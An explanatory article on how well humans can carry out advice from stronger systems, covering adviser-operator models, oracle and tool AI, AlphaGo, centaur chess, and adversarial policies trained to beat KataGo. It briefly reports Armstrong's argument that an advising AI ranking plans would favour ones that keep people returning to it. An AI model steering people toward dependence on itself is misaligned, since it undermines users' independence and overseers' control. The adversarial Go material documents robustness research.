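# Can a human faithfully follow advice from a far more capable system toward a goal?

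## What it means to follow a stronger system's advice

People often act on recommendations from systems that outperform them at the task. Chess players copy moves from engines, airline pilots climb or descend when a computer instructs them to, and doctors consult diagnostic programs. A person who follows such advice might achieve as much as the system could by acting itself, or might achieve much less. How much is lost, and at what point, matters for everyday uses of AI and for proposals to restrict very powerful AI to giving advice.

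The most familiar case of following a stronger system's advice is driving with a navigation app. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as an aid to human intellect, describes AI advisers as the next step after such tools. Suppose a driver wants to reach a hospital across a city she has never visited. The app has the street map and current traffic, compares many routes in a moment, and shows her one turn at a time while she steers. Whether she gets there as fast as the app's route allows depends on the answers to three separate questions.

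A driver following a navigation system may not be able to understand or perform every step. She can easily follow "Turn left in 200 metres", but she may be unable to cross four lanes of dense traffic in the next 80 metres, or to turn into a street whose sign she cannot read.

A person who is able to follow advice may still not follow it. For example, a driver who is advised to turn left, and could, may go straight on because she dislikes the tunnel or because a passenger was talking.

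She may not be able to tell whether the advice serves her goal. If two hospitals have the same name and the app picks the wrong one, every turn will be as clear and easy as before, and she may follow them all perfectly to the wrong place.

Drivers following directions are better off than many other people who take advice, because they can glance at a map and see roughly where the route leads. A reader's comment beneath *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 essay criticising an AI research group, contrasts driving directions with big, complicated plans that people follow without understanding why. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* gives examples of steps such a plan might include: implement this algorithm, fund that laboratory, send this email to a politician. A person could understand and perform each step without knowing what they would accomplish together.

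### Adviser, operator and relay

Call the more capable system the adviser and the human who receives its recommendations the operator. The adviser recommends actions and carries none of them out. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which concerns one AI model consulting a stronger one, draws the line sharply. The adviser there sees the whole record of the task but cannot use tools, take actions or submit the final answer. The model that receives the guidance may follow, adapt or ignore it, and remains responsible for everything that happens next. Put a human in that model's place and the arrangement is the driver's. (The word "operator" has another use that can confuse. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) it means a user who does the high-level planning and calls on an AI for subtasks, which is close to the reverse.)

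Following advice faithfully means doing what the adviser recommends, how and when the adviser intended, without substituting one's own judgement. A driver who turns one street earlier than advised because it looks equivalent is not following faithfully, even if she arrives sooner.

An operator who carries out every instruction and adds no judgement is a relay. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, came close to creating a pure relay by having people hold face-to-face conversations in which they spoke only a chatbot's words, repeating them aloud as they heard them. They named the hybrid an "echoborg", a variety of what the psychologist Stanley Milgram had called a "cyranoid", a person who speaks someone else's words. *The Body That Speaks* points out that the speaker still supplies the gaze, facial expression and posture, and that a pause before a thoughtful remark means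 something different from a pause before joining in a laugh. A relay is therefore exact only in what the instructions specify, and the operator fills in the rest, whether or not anyone intends it.

Most operators are not relays, and it helps to have a measure of how far they fall short. Define a policy as a rule that says what to do in each situation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, consider an operator who already has a baseline policy, the one they would follow unaided, and who receives a recommended policy from an algorithm. An adherence level, written θ and running from 0 to 1, gives the mixture that results:

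effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

The operator follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) lets θ vary with the situation and the recommended action, so a driver might accept nearly every ordinary turn but rarely follow an instruction to leave a motorway she knows well. In that model the adviser may also give no advice and leave the operator to act as they otherwise would.

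### Observe, advise, act

The basic model is a loop. At each moment the operator reports what they see, the adviser returns a message, and the operator acts on it. The action changes the situation and the loop starts again. (In a car the phone makes most of the reports by itself, from satellite positioning.)

Suppose the adviser, if it acted directly, would use a policy that picks each action based on everything observed so far. It can apply the same policy to the operator's reports and send the chosen action as its message. If the reports contain what the adviser would have observed, and the operator performs each action exactly, then after one round the world is in the same state as if the adviser had acted. The next report therefore contains what the adviser would have observed next, the next message is the action it would have taken, and the same holds for every later round. If chance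 is involved, each possible sequence of events has the same probability either way. The operator therefore carries out the adviser's policy without needing to know it.

Game theorists have a related and more general result called the revelation principle. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) states informally that if players can reach an outcome by exchanging messages with a mediator, they can also reach it by telling the mediator everything they know and being told which action to play. In the proof in *Hidden-Role Games* (2023), the mediator simulates each player, gives the simulation the real player's observations, lets it reason and communicate as the player would have, and passes its chosen action to the real player. Since all the discussion can happen within the mediator, an instruction alone can in theory achieve as much as a long explanation,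 although a human may want the explanation before agreeing to act.

The principle holds only if no player stands to gain by departing from the protocol. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) analyse players who report private information to a mediator, receive private recommendations and then choose their own actions. The mediator has to guard against a "double deviation", in which a player first misreports and then disobeys. An operator who shares the adviser's goal has no motive to do this, but can still misreport or depart from the advice by accident. Following advice faithfully therefore requires both reporting accurately and doing exactly what is advised. A driver who forgets to enter the height of her van may obey every instruction as far as a low bridge, while one who enters it correctly can still miss the exit.

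Even an operator who makes no mistakes may keep the pair from performing at the adviser's level. The adviser learns only what the operator notices and passes on, so it can't account for a flooded road when planning a route until the operator reports it. Speech and screens also limit how much the two can communicate, and some skills, such as balancing a bicycle, are very hard to convey in messages. The operator needs time to hear, understand and act on the advice, and can take only the actions that their body and equipment allow.

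Traffic engineers have quantified several of these limits. *Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-Grained Advisory Autonomy* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies drivers who receive real-time guidance so that their cars affect the surrounding traffic much as automated cars would. The guidance is based only on the gap to the vehicle in front, the rate at which that gap is changing, and the car's own speed, and it gives the driver a single target, either a speed or an acceleration. Since nobody can respond to new commands ten times a second, each target stays in force for a set hold time, which ranges in the paper from a tenth of a second to 40 seconds. *Integrated Analysis of Coarse-Grained Guidance for Traffic Flow Stability* (Li, Dong and Wu, 2023) adds the driver's reaction delay and errors in the size of the response to a model of this kind. A longer hold makes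 the guidance easier to follow, but if a car ahead brakes just after an update, the advice doesn't change until the next one.

The operator can also let the adviser do things it couldn't do alone. A person can sign a contract or walk into a building, and a program on a server may have no other way of doing either. An adviser that works through a human is at a disadvantage only compared with one that can act well on its own.

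An operator who acts as a relay carries out a mistaken or hostile policy as exactly as a good one. The operator and adviser together are equivalent to the adviser acting alone, whether or not the operator can judge the advice, but that ability affects whether acting as a relay is a good idea.

### Fixed instructions and live advice

A plan is a course of action toward a goal, and a person can receive it all at once or piece by piece. Before navigation apps, a driver might write down a dozen turns and set off. An app can instead revise its advice at every junction. The written directions correspond to a loop in which the reports stop at departure.

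A written list of instructions works as well as live advice when nothing unexpected can happen. Otherwise, the list fails at the first surprise it has no branch for, such as "if the bridge is closed, take the river road". If the operator could report any of three things at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of reports, and a complete list has to cover them all. Live advice needs only ten messages, one for each situation that actually arises. No one has found a short rule for playing chess like an engine, but sometimes a short rule does cover every branch, as "keep your right hand on the wall" does in many mazes. The operator can then memorise the whole policy and needs no further contact.

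Live advice also corrects for the operator's own errors. After a missed turn, the sheet of paper is nearly useless, while the app computes a new route from the car's current position. Armstrong describes a drawback in *Tools versus agents*. Almost any plan works better with the adviser supervising it, so a system that ranks plans by how well they would work will favour those that bring people back to it for more feedback. An operator who relies on such a plan and then loses contact may be worse off than one with a sheet of paper.

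Many arrangements fall between the two. In *Ask Your Advisor*, the weaker model can consult its advisor only at certain recurring points in the work, such as when progress has stalled and it is about to make a new plan.

### Oracles, tools, agents and centaurs

Writers on AI use the terms "oracle" and "tool AI" for systems that advise. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A tool AI works out what would achieve a goal and reports it, leaving people to act. According to *Tool AI*, an entry in an online reference on AI safety, the term comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example was Google Maps.

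Karnofsky's definition, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, compares two programs, a tool and an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well.

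The terms "oracle" and "tool" overlap but have different meanings. An oracle is a system whose only permitted output is answers, however it works internally. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an oracle could be either a tool without goals or a goal-seeking agent that can act only by answering. Karnofsky's tool has no goals of its own, and people have long disputed whether that makes its advice safer.

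"Agent" has an even looser meaning, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition. They say OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses a language model's control over its own process and its use of tools. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) identifies a common element, which is that an agent can break a given goal into subtasks and execute each one without direct human intervention. The main difference from an adviser is that an agent carries out the actions it chooses. The same model can fill either role, depending on whether its output goes to a person or directly to the controls.

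A centaur is a human-machine team in which the human makes the final decision. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) adds that the human frames the problem and directs the work. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), which takes the term from chess, says the team achieves synergy when its expected result is better than either member's alone, a stricter standard than beating the unaided human. A human who perfectly relays a chess engine's moves can only equal the engine. To do better, the human must sometimes depart from the advice and be right to do so, so a centaur that aims for synergy is not trying to follow advice faithfully.

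### Two readings of "any plan"

The claim that a human could carry out any plan a more capable adviser came up with can be read narrowly, as covering only plans made of steps the human can perform, or widely, as covering any plan the adviser could carry out with its own means.

The narrow claim is nearly true by definition, except that a person may be able to perform each step alone but not all of them together. Someone who can run a kilometre in four minutes cannot necessarily run forty at that pace, and someone who can copy a digit correctly will make a mistake somewhere in a million digits. If "can perform" covers the whole sequence, in order and on time, then whether the operator follows the advice depends only on whether they are willing.

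The wide claim is the disputed one. Taken literally, it requires a human operator to be able to execute, on the adviser's instructions, every policy the adviser could run directly. That fails in simple cases, such as a program that adjusts a motor a thousand times a second, which no person could reproduce by hand. The loss from working through a particular operator is the gap between the best expected result the adviser could get by acting directly and the best it could get by instructing that operator.

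A defender of the wide claim can argue that a person following instructions could perhaps achieve every result the adviser could bring about directly, though probably by a different and slower route. The operator cannot adjust the motor but can install the controller that does. *Superintelligence 15* attributes a supporting view to Bostrom, that oracles, tools and autonomous systems could all more or less emulate one another and so do not differ in their ultimate capabilities. The same summary warns that human involvement may be prohibitively slow, and some goals must be reached quickly. An operator who switches on a machine that then acts by itself has also carried out an instruction, but from that moment an agent is doing the work. If such steps count as following advice, the wide claim is much easier to defend but tells us less about advice.

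## Playing a machine's moves in chess and Go

The clearest cases of a person performing at the level of a stronger system come from board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. AlphaGo ran on servers in the United States. According to Wikipedia, Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member and amateur 6-dan player, placed its stones on the board.

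Huang sat across the board from Lee with a monitor in view. The Verge Today's *Alphago vs lee sedol go game recap* describes him waiting for AlphaGo's choice to appear on a virtual board, then playing it like a puppet, with no visible reaction. AlphaGo won four games to one. Huang had helped to develop the program and knew it well, as Leiden University (2016) reports, but he didn't need that knowledge to play its moves. On his own he would have had little chance against Lee. Lee had looked through AlphaGo's earlier games, judged that it played like a top amateur, and so predicted that he would crush it, according to SMARTmania's Czech retrospective *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*.

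Huang's restraint mattered most at move 37 of the second game. Almost every commentator said no human would play it, and Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Huang placed the stone as easily as any other. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and went on to lose. An operator who played only the moves that looked right to him might have followed most of AlphaGo's advice but rejected this move, losing the program's help where its judgement differed most from a human's.

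Huang relayed the program's mistakes just as exactly. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo estimated only one person in 10,000 would have thought of. AlphaGo had not predicted it and lost, with Huang placing every stone as the screen directed.

Strong Go programs are now much easier to get, so almost anyone who knows the rules could play a program's moves on the board, as Huang did for AlphaGo. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes a 2026 demonstration in which AI agents built a Go application around an open-source engine in roughly 20 minutes. Lee played it briefly and thought it was stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced.

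### Engine moves in chess

Chess players have long been able to copy moves from engines, as they call chess-playing programs, and some do so when the rules forbid it. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, reports that the website Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. A few of them belong to grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title. FIDE, the international chess federation, banned the grandmaster Igor Rausis for six years in a cheating case. (Some events allow engines openly, and tournaments of that kind go back to 1998.)

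These cases are only indirect evidence that relayed moves make a player stronger. We can't tell from an account closure how many moves the player copied, or how the games would have gone without them. Still, a grandmaster would have little reason to risk a career by copying an engine unless its moves were better.

Keren measured the gain in games between programs. Both players were copies of the chess engine Stockfish set to an Elo rating of 1500, roughly the level of a person past the beginner stage. A third copy, rated 3190 and stronger than the world champion, could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. Keren scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged each result over a million games.

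He compared three rules for deciding when to help. The simplest picked moments at random. Under a threshold rule, the helper intervened when White's expected score differed enough between the helper's move and the moves the weak player was likely to make. The most elaborate rule also estimated what the hint would be worth if the helper saved it for later in the game.

| Hints per game | Random moments | Threshold rule | Rule that values waiting |
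|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

One well-timed hint helped more than five random ones, and a single random hint did not help. A strong move helps little when any sensible move would do or when the weaker player can't follow it up.

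For comparison, the Elo formula converts a rating gap into an expected score. A gap of 1,690 points gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−1690/400)) ≈ 0.9999

so a 1500-rated player who relayed every move would beat an equal opponent practically every time. Four well-timed hints, at 0.907, bring about four fifths of that gain. The opponents here were as weak as the player receiving help, though. Against a world champion, a 1500-rated player with four excellent moves would presumably still lose because of all the others.

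People would probably gain less than the simulated players, because they are worse at converting an advantage into a win. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the 1500-rated programs averaged 0.81, while humans of similar rating on the website Lichess averaged 0.64. Keren takes 0.08 as the typical shortfall and estimates that one well-timed hint would bring a human to about 0.63. He derived that figure from records of ordinary games and has not yet tried the hints on people.

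### How little information a game needs

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. SMARTmania gives the usual averages for chess as about 35 legal moves in a position and about 80 moves in a game, 40 of them by each player. Relaying one side of a game therefore takes

log₂ 35 ≈ 5.13 bits per move, and 40 × 5.13 ≈ 205 bits per game.

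That is 26 bytes, about the size of a 26-character text message. In Go, a player has around 250 options per move and makes about 75 of the game's 150 moves, so one side's moves take around 600 bits.

The count of 205 assumes that the adviser and the operator number the legal moves in the same order. People usually name squares instead. Saying which of the 64 squares a piece leaves and which it enters takes 12 bits per move, or 480 over the game. The operator also has to tell the adviser the opponent's moves, which takes another 205 bits. A game can last for hours, and the operator could pass all of this on by speaking for a few seconds at each turn.

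A move that is hard to find takes no more information to communicate than an obvious one. When AlphaGo chose move 37, its servers did all the calculation. About 325 points on the board were free, so naming any one of them took about 8.3 bits.

Instructions fixed before the game would be far longer, because they need a branch for every sequence of replies. With 35 possible replies at each of 40 turns, there are 35⁴⁰ sequences, or roughly 6 × 10⁶¹. A person playing without live advice therefore needs a short plan that works in many different games, and researchers found one for beating some of the strongest Go programs.

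### A plan that a program found and a person learned

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine beat several superhuman Go programs without computer help during play. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. The winning strategy came from another program, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues had trained to beat such programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The group included Pelrine and researchers from FAR AI, a non-profit research institute.

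They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They had a second program, the adversary, play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. While choosing a move, the adversary could run KataGo's neural network to predict the reply. The researchers made the task harder as training went on, first by moving from early versions of KataGo to the latest one, then by letting that version search further ahead.

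The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained a new adversary, which won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 "visits" per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

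The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a Go novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of games with human players. The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting one kind of position that KataGo evaluates badly, in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a closed loop. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the loop is captured.

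Pelrine studied records of the adversary's games and worked out how to reproduce the result:

1. Build a group of stones and lure the program into surrounding it, so that the program's own stones form a loop.
2. Surround the loop from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program's search reveals the danger.

Throughout, the player must hold enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. Mezha quotes Pelrine as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

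Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. In the remaining game the capture worked, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against another program, Leela Zero, playing at 4,096 visits.

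The adversary did much worse against Leela Zero, winning 8 of 132 games. The comparison is rough, because Leela Zero was searching up to 40,000 visits in those games and nine games is a small sample. But the adversary also predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, which was a handicap because Leela Zero often played different moves. A person relaying the adversary's moves would have had the same problem, while Pelrine understood what the moves were for and could adapt them to the new opponent.

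### Repairs, and plans that were harder to learn

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions containing these loops. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that made only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that version, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move.

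Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

- **More practice on loop positions.** One new adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training, and another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.
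- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training, the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

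The defences made attacks harder to find, and training against a known attack usually worked well against that attack but less well against small variations on it. Tseng and colleagues point out that people find these loops easy to understand and can quickly tell a novice how to defend against them.

Pelrine also tried to learn several of the new attacks, with mixed success. One builds a bigger loop, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that Pelrine made it work on the third attempt, against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another depends on an intricate shape inside the loop and took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. Pelrine succeeded with it only after adding a diversion that the adversary does not appear to use, a threat to capture other valuable stones at the critical moment.

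The third, the "gift attack", leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, which can revive an opponent's group that looked dead. The adversary won 91% of games with it at 512 visits. Pelrine carried it out when KataGo used one visit per move, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. Pelrine could set up the right shapes, but KataGo did not give away the stones. The researchers suspect that the values of moves across the board must be narrowly balanced, so that KataGo searches the area enough to play the bad move but not enough to discover its consequences. The adversary can probably control that balance far more precisely than a person can.

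A live relay would avoid this difficulty. If the adversary had chosen the moves during the game, each one would have reflected the balance, and Pelrine would not have needed to know about it. A plan learned beforehand includes only what the person understood and remembered.

### Why these games are easy to relay

Relaying a machine's moves works so well in chess and Go because these games have several features that many other activities lack. Not all games have them, since football, for example, demands physical skill. Outside games, typing a program's commands into a computer is about as easy as relaying a chess move, but repeating an adviser's suggestions to the seller while buying a house is harder.

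Both games offer a small set of exact moves. Once Huang put a stone on the right intersection, the way he placed it could not make the move less effective. But the house buyer, if told to "ask for a lower price", would still have to choose a tone and an expression, and could sound too eager even when given the exact words.

The board also shows everything relevant to the position. Once AlphaGo had Lee's latest move, it had the same information about the state of the game as he did. The buyer in a negotiation can't see the seller's bank balance or other offers, and may not tell the system about a passing remark that seemed unimportant.

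Players usually have time to receive a move and make it. Lee could spend 12 minutes on one reply without anyone thinking it odd. Relaying advice would be much harder in a chess game with one minute per player, or in a negotiation, where a long silence before every answer would make the other side suspicious.

The moves also take no manual skill. Anyone who can pick up a knight can play a grandmaster's move, but a beginner with perfect instructions would still play the violin or weld a pipe badly.

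A game also ends in a clear result. People can test programs over thousands of games to learn which is stronger before relying on one, so an operator doesn't have to judge each move. In a negotiation, by contrast, the buyer may never find out whether other words would have brought a lower price. Even in Go, a good record against ordinary opponents can mislead. A person relaying KataGo's moves against Pelrine would probably have lost, although Pelrine thought a human would easily spot the threatened loop. An operator who noticed the danger in those games would have done better to overrule the program, even though ignoring his own opinion worked best at move 37.

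## Centaur chess, from 1998 to the present

Some chess players have tried to do better than an engine by combining its advice with their own judgement. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He later proposed "advanced chess", in which both players consult computers during the game but choose their own moves.

Kasparov played the first advanced chess match in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game. In four of the six games they could consult an engine, and in the other two a database of about a million past games. The match ended 3–3. León hosted more of these events in the following years, and Viswanathan Anand won three in a row. Since both players had the same help, the results don't show whether a person with an engine beats an engine alone.

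### The freestyle tournaments

In freestyle chess, people, programs and mixed teams competed against one another and could use any help they liked. Between 2005 and 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events, on a server run by the German chess software company ChessBase.

In the first tournament, the machines with the most powerful hardware did badly. Two entries from the Hydra project, running on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Another program, Dieb Fritz, got further without human help, but a grandmaster using a weaker machine "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

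Two amateurs from New Hampshire won the tournament under the name "ZackS". Steven Cramton was a school soccer coach with a US chess rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen was a database administrator rated 1381. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three ordinary computers. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Some spectators wrongly suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them.

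Machines did better in later freestyle tournaments. The team Zor_champ, running on Hydra hardware, won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In the sixth, a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished ahead of more than a hundred other entrants to win the qualifying stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won the final. Shoresh and Loewenstein write that centaurs consistently took first place in these tournaments, but that is true of the second only if people helped to choose Zor_champ's moves.

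### What the human players did

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they usually picked three or fewer candidates, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. They divided the candidates between them and explored where each led. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of different engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

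The two men therefore decided what the engines would analyse and which engine to trust. They thought they did this well because they knew how each program evaluated particular kinds of position. They also tried to spot what the programs missed because of the "horizon effect", in which a program overlooks a consequence that lies just beyond its search depth.

They also used information about their opponent. For the third game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the server. When Dobrov began spending two or three minutes on each move, they concluded that he had not prepared for it. Engine analysis of the position alone could not have shown this.

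At move 23 of that game, almost every engine's first choice was to advance a pawn at the side of the board. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, because they thought Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. Dobrov moved his queen, they made the engines' pawn move one turn later, and they eventually won. We can't tell whether overriding the engines helped, since Cramton and Stephen might also have won by advancing the pawn first and then moving the queen.

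Their judgement sometimes failed. In an earlier match they ran short of time in a complicated position, chose a poor bishop move and were soon close to losing.

Chess skill seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a study that found no correspondence between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results in freestyle events. According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the human's usual job was to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed.

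### Regan's comparison with engines alone

A tournament has only one winner, and faster hardware or a lucky pairing can affect who wins. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to analyse 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance included at least 100 moves.

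Regan ranked the performances in three ways: by the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, by the average error per move, and by a version of that average that gives less weight to errors made when one side is already well ahead. A move's error is how much it worsened the position in Stockfish's evaluation.

The two groups were almost the same size, so if they had played equally well, each would have taken about half the top places. When players were ranked by matching moves, freestyle players took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. When they were ranked by either measure of error, freestyle players took slightly less than half of the top places.

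Regan attributes the weaker showing on errors to one set of engine games, run by a group called CEGT. In those games the engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. The engines' extra time may explain part of the difference.

A high matching rate is also ambiguous. The teams may have found good moves that the engines of the time missed. But two moves are often almost equally good, and a team that tends to choose the same one as Stockfish will match it more often without playing any better. Regan had seen a version of this problem in an earlier study, which used the engine Rybka 3 to judge teams that had often relied on older versions of Rybka. He repeated the work with Stockfish to reduce that bias. The new data suggest that freestyle teams were at least close to the best engines of 2005 to 2008,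 but do not establish a clear advantage.

### A simulated centaur

The freestyle results can't separate the value of a player's own moves from the value of knowing when to prefer them. Shoresh and Loewenstein studied the second skill by itself, using a simulated team of two programs that didn't search ahead. Maia was trained only on human games to play like a person rated about 1900, while Leela learned only by playing against itself.

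The team played against the engine Stockfish. When Maia and Leela proposed the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between the two proposals. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared several managers:

- **Random choice.** This manager picked either partner with equal probability.
- **An expert.** A stronger version of Stockfish evaluated both moves and chose the one it preferred.
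- **A trained manager.** This neural network saw the position but not the proposed moves. It started with no knowledge of chess and learned from results which partner to trust in which positions. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where the partners disagreed and played the game to the end from each of the two moves.
- **A near-perfect manager.** This one simulated the rest of the game after each proposed move, using the actual opponent program, and chose the move that led to the better result.

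Each manager played 1,000 games, one with each colour from 500 opening positions. With partners of nearly equal strength, the average scores, from 0 for losing every game to 1 for winning every game, were:

| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Random choice | between the two |
| Expert, shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Expert, best result | 0.50 |
| Trained manager | 0.54 |
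| Near-perfect manager | 0.80 |

Every manager except random choice achieved synergy. At its deepest search, the expert would have scored 0.94 by playing the games itself, but surprisingly it scored only 0.50 by choosing between its partners' moves. Making it stronger hardly helped. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, even though its weaker partners might not see the follow-up.

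The trained manager had much less knowledge of chess but had learned about its partners. Shoresh and Loewenstein examined the network and found that it gave more attention to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack, but no special attention to the moves Maia or Leela would propose. It seems to have recognised the kinds of position in which each partner did well, without evaluating the moves.

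A person would find that knowledge hard to use. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where the manager chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, using features that players understand, such as the number of pieces, the number of available moves and the king's freedom to move. Each feature differed only slightly, and none gave a rule as simple as "trust Maia in endgames". A deep neural network that combined the features still scored 0.47, but a manager that used a simple weighted sum of them chose the same partner every time.

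They then made the teams unequal by pairing Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela, and had them play stronger opponents. With the weakest version, the expert and the trained manager both still outperformed Leela playing alone. With the two stronger versions, only the near-perfect manager did.

Maia could therefore still help a much better player. But the near-perfect manager rarely chose Maia's moves, which suggests that most of the benefit came from a few important decisions that the other managers could not find. No real player could copy the near-perfect manager, because it knew exactly how the opponent would reply. Some of its advantage came from that foresight, so a player who knew only Leela's weaknesses would gain less.

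The experiment also included no people. Maia predicts human moves correctly a little over half the time, and a human centaur can do more than pick one of two moves. Cramton and Stephen, for example, could ask an engine to look further into a line they found promising.

### Stronger engines and drawn games

Engines have become much stronger since the freestyle tournaments, and correspondence chess shows how this has affected the people who use them. Players have several days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines even in its world championship, so every finalist can be a centaur.

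Wins have become rarer in the correspondence chess world championship. The champion in the final that ended in 2011 won six of his 16 games and drew the rest (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*). The champion in the final of 2015 to 2018 won three (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*).

Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. According to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on Chess.com, only 17 of the championship's 136 games were decisive, and one player lost 13 of them. Of the 120 games that didn't involve that player, four were decisive. Edwards had two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that winning at this level has become very difficult.

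The next final had 126 draws and no decisive games, according to a post in the Lichess discussion *ELO rating*. One finalist, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event, and a player quoted by Blass in *Chess is a Draw* said in May 2024 that all the other games had been drawn. The championship ended in 2025 with ten joint winners. The 34th final began in 2024 and had 13 draws and no wins at the time of the Lichess post's count. The 2024 Candidates event, one stage below the final, had 136 draws and one decisive game. The loser made a serious mistake, playing a move that was not among the engine's top five suggestions.

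Organisers have looked for ways to separate the players. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, an online discussion started by Uski, one participant mentions an experimental tournament with imposed openings. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* discusses another idea, splitting the points 3–1 instead of 2–2 when one side ends a drawn game with more material.

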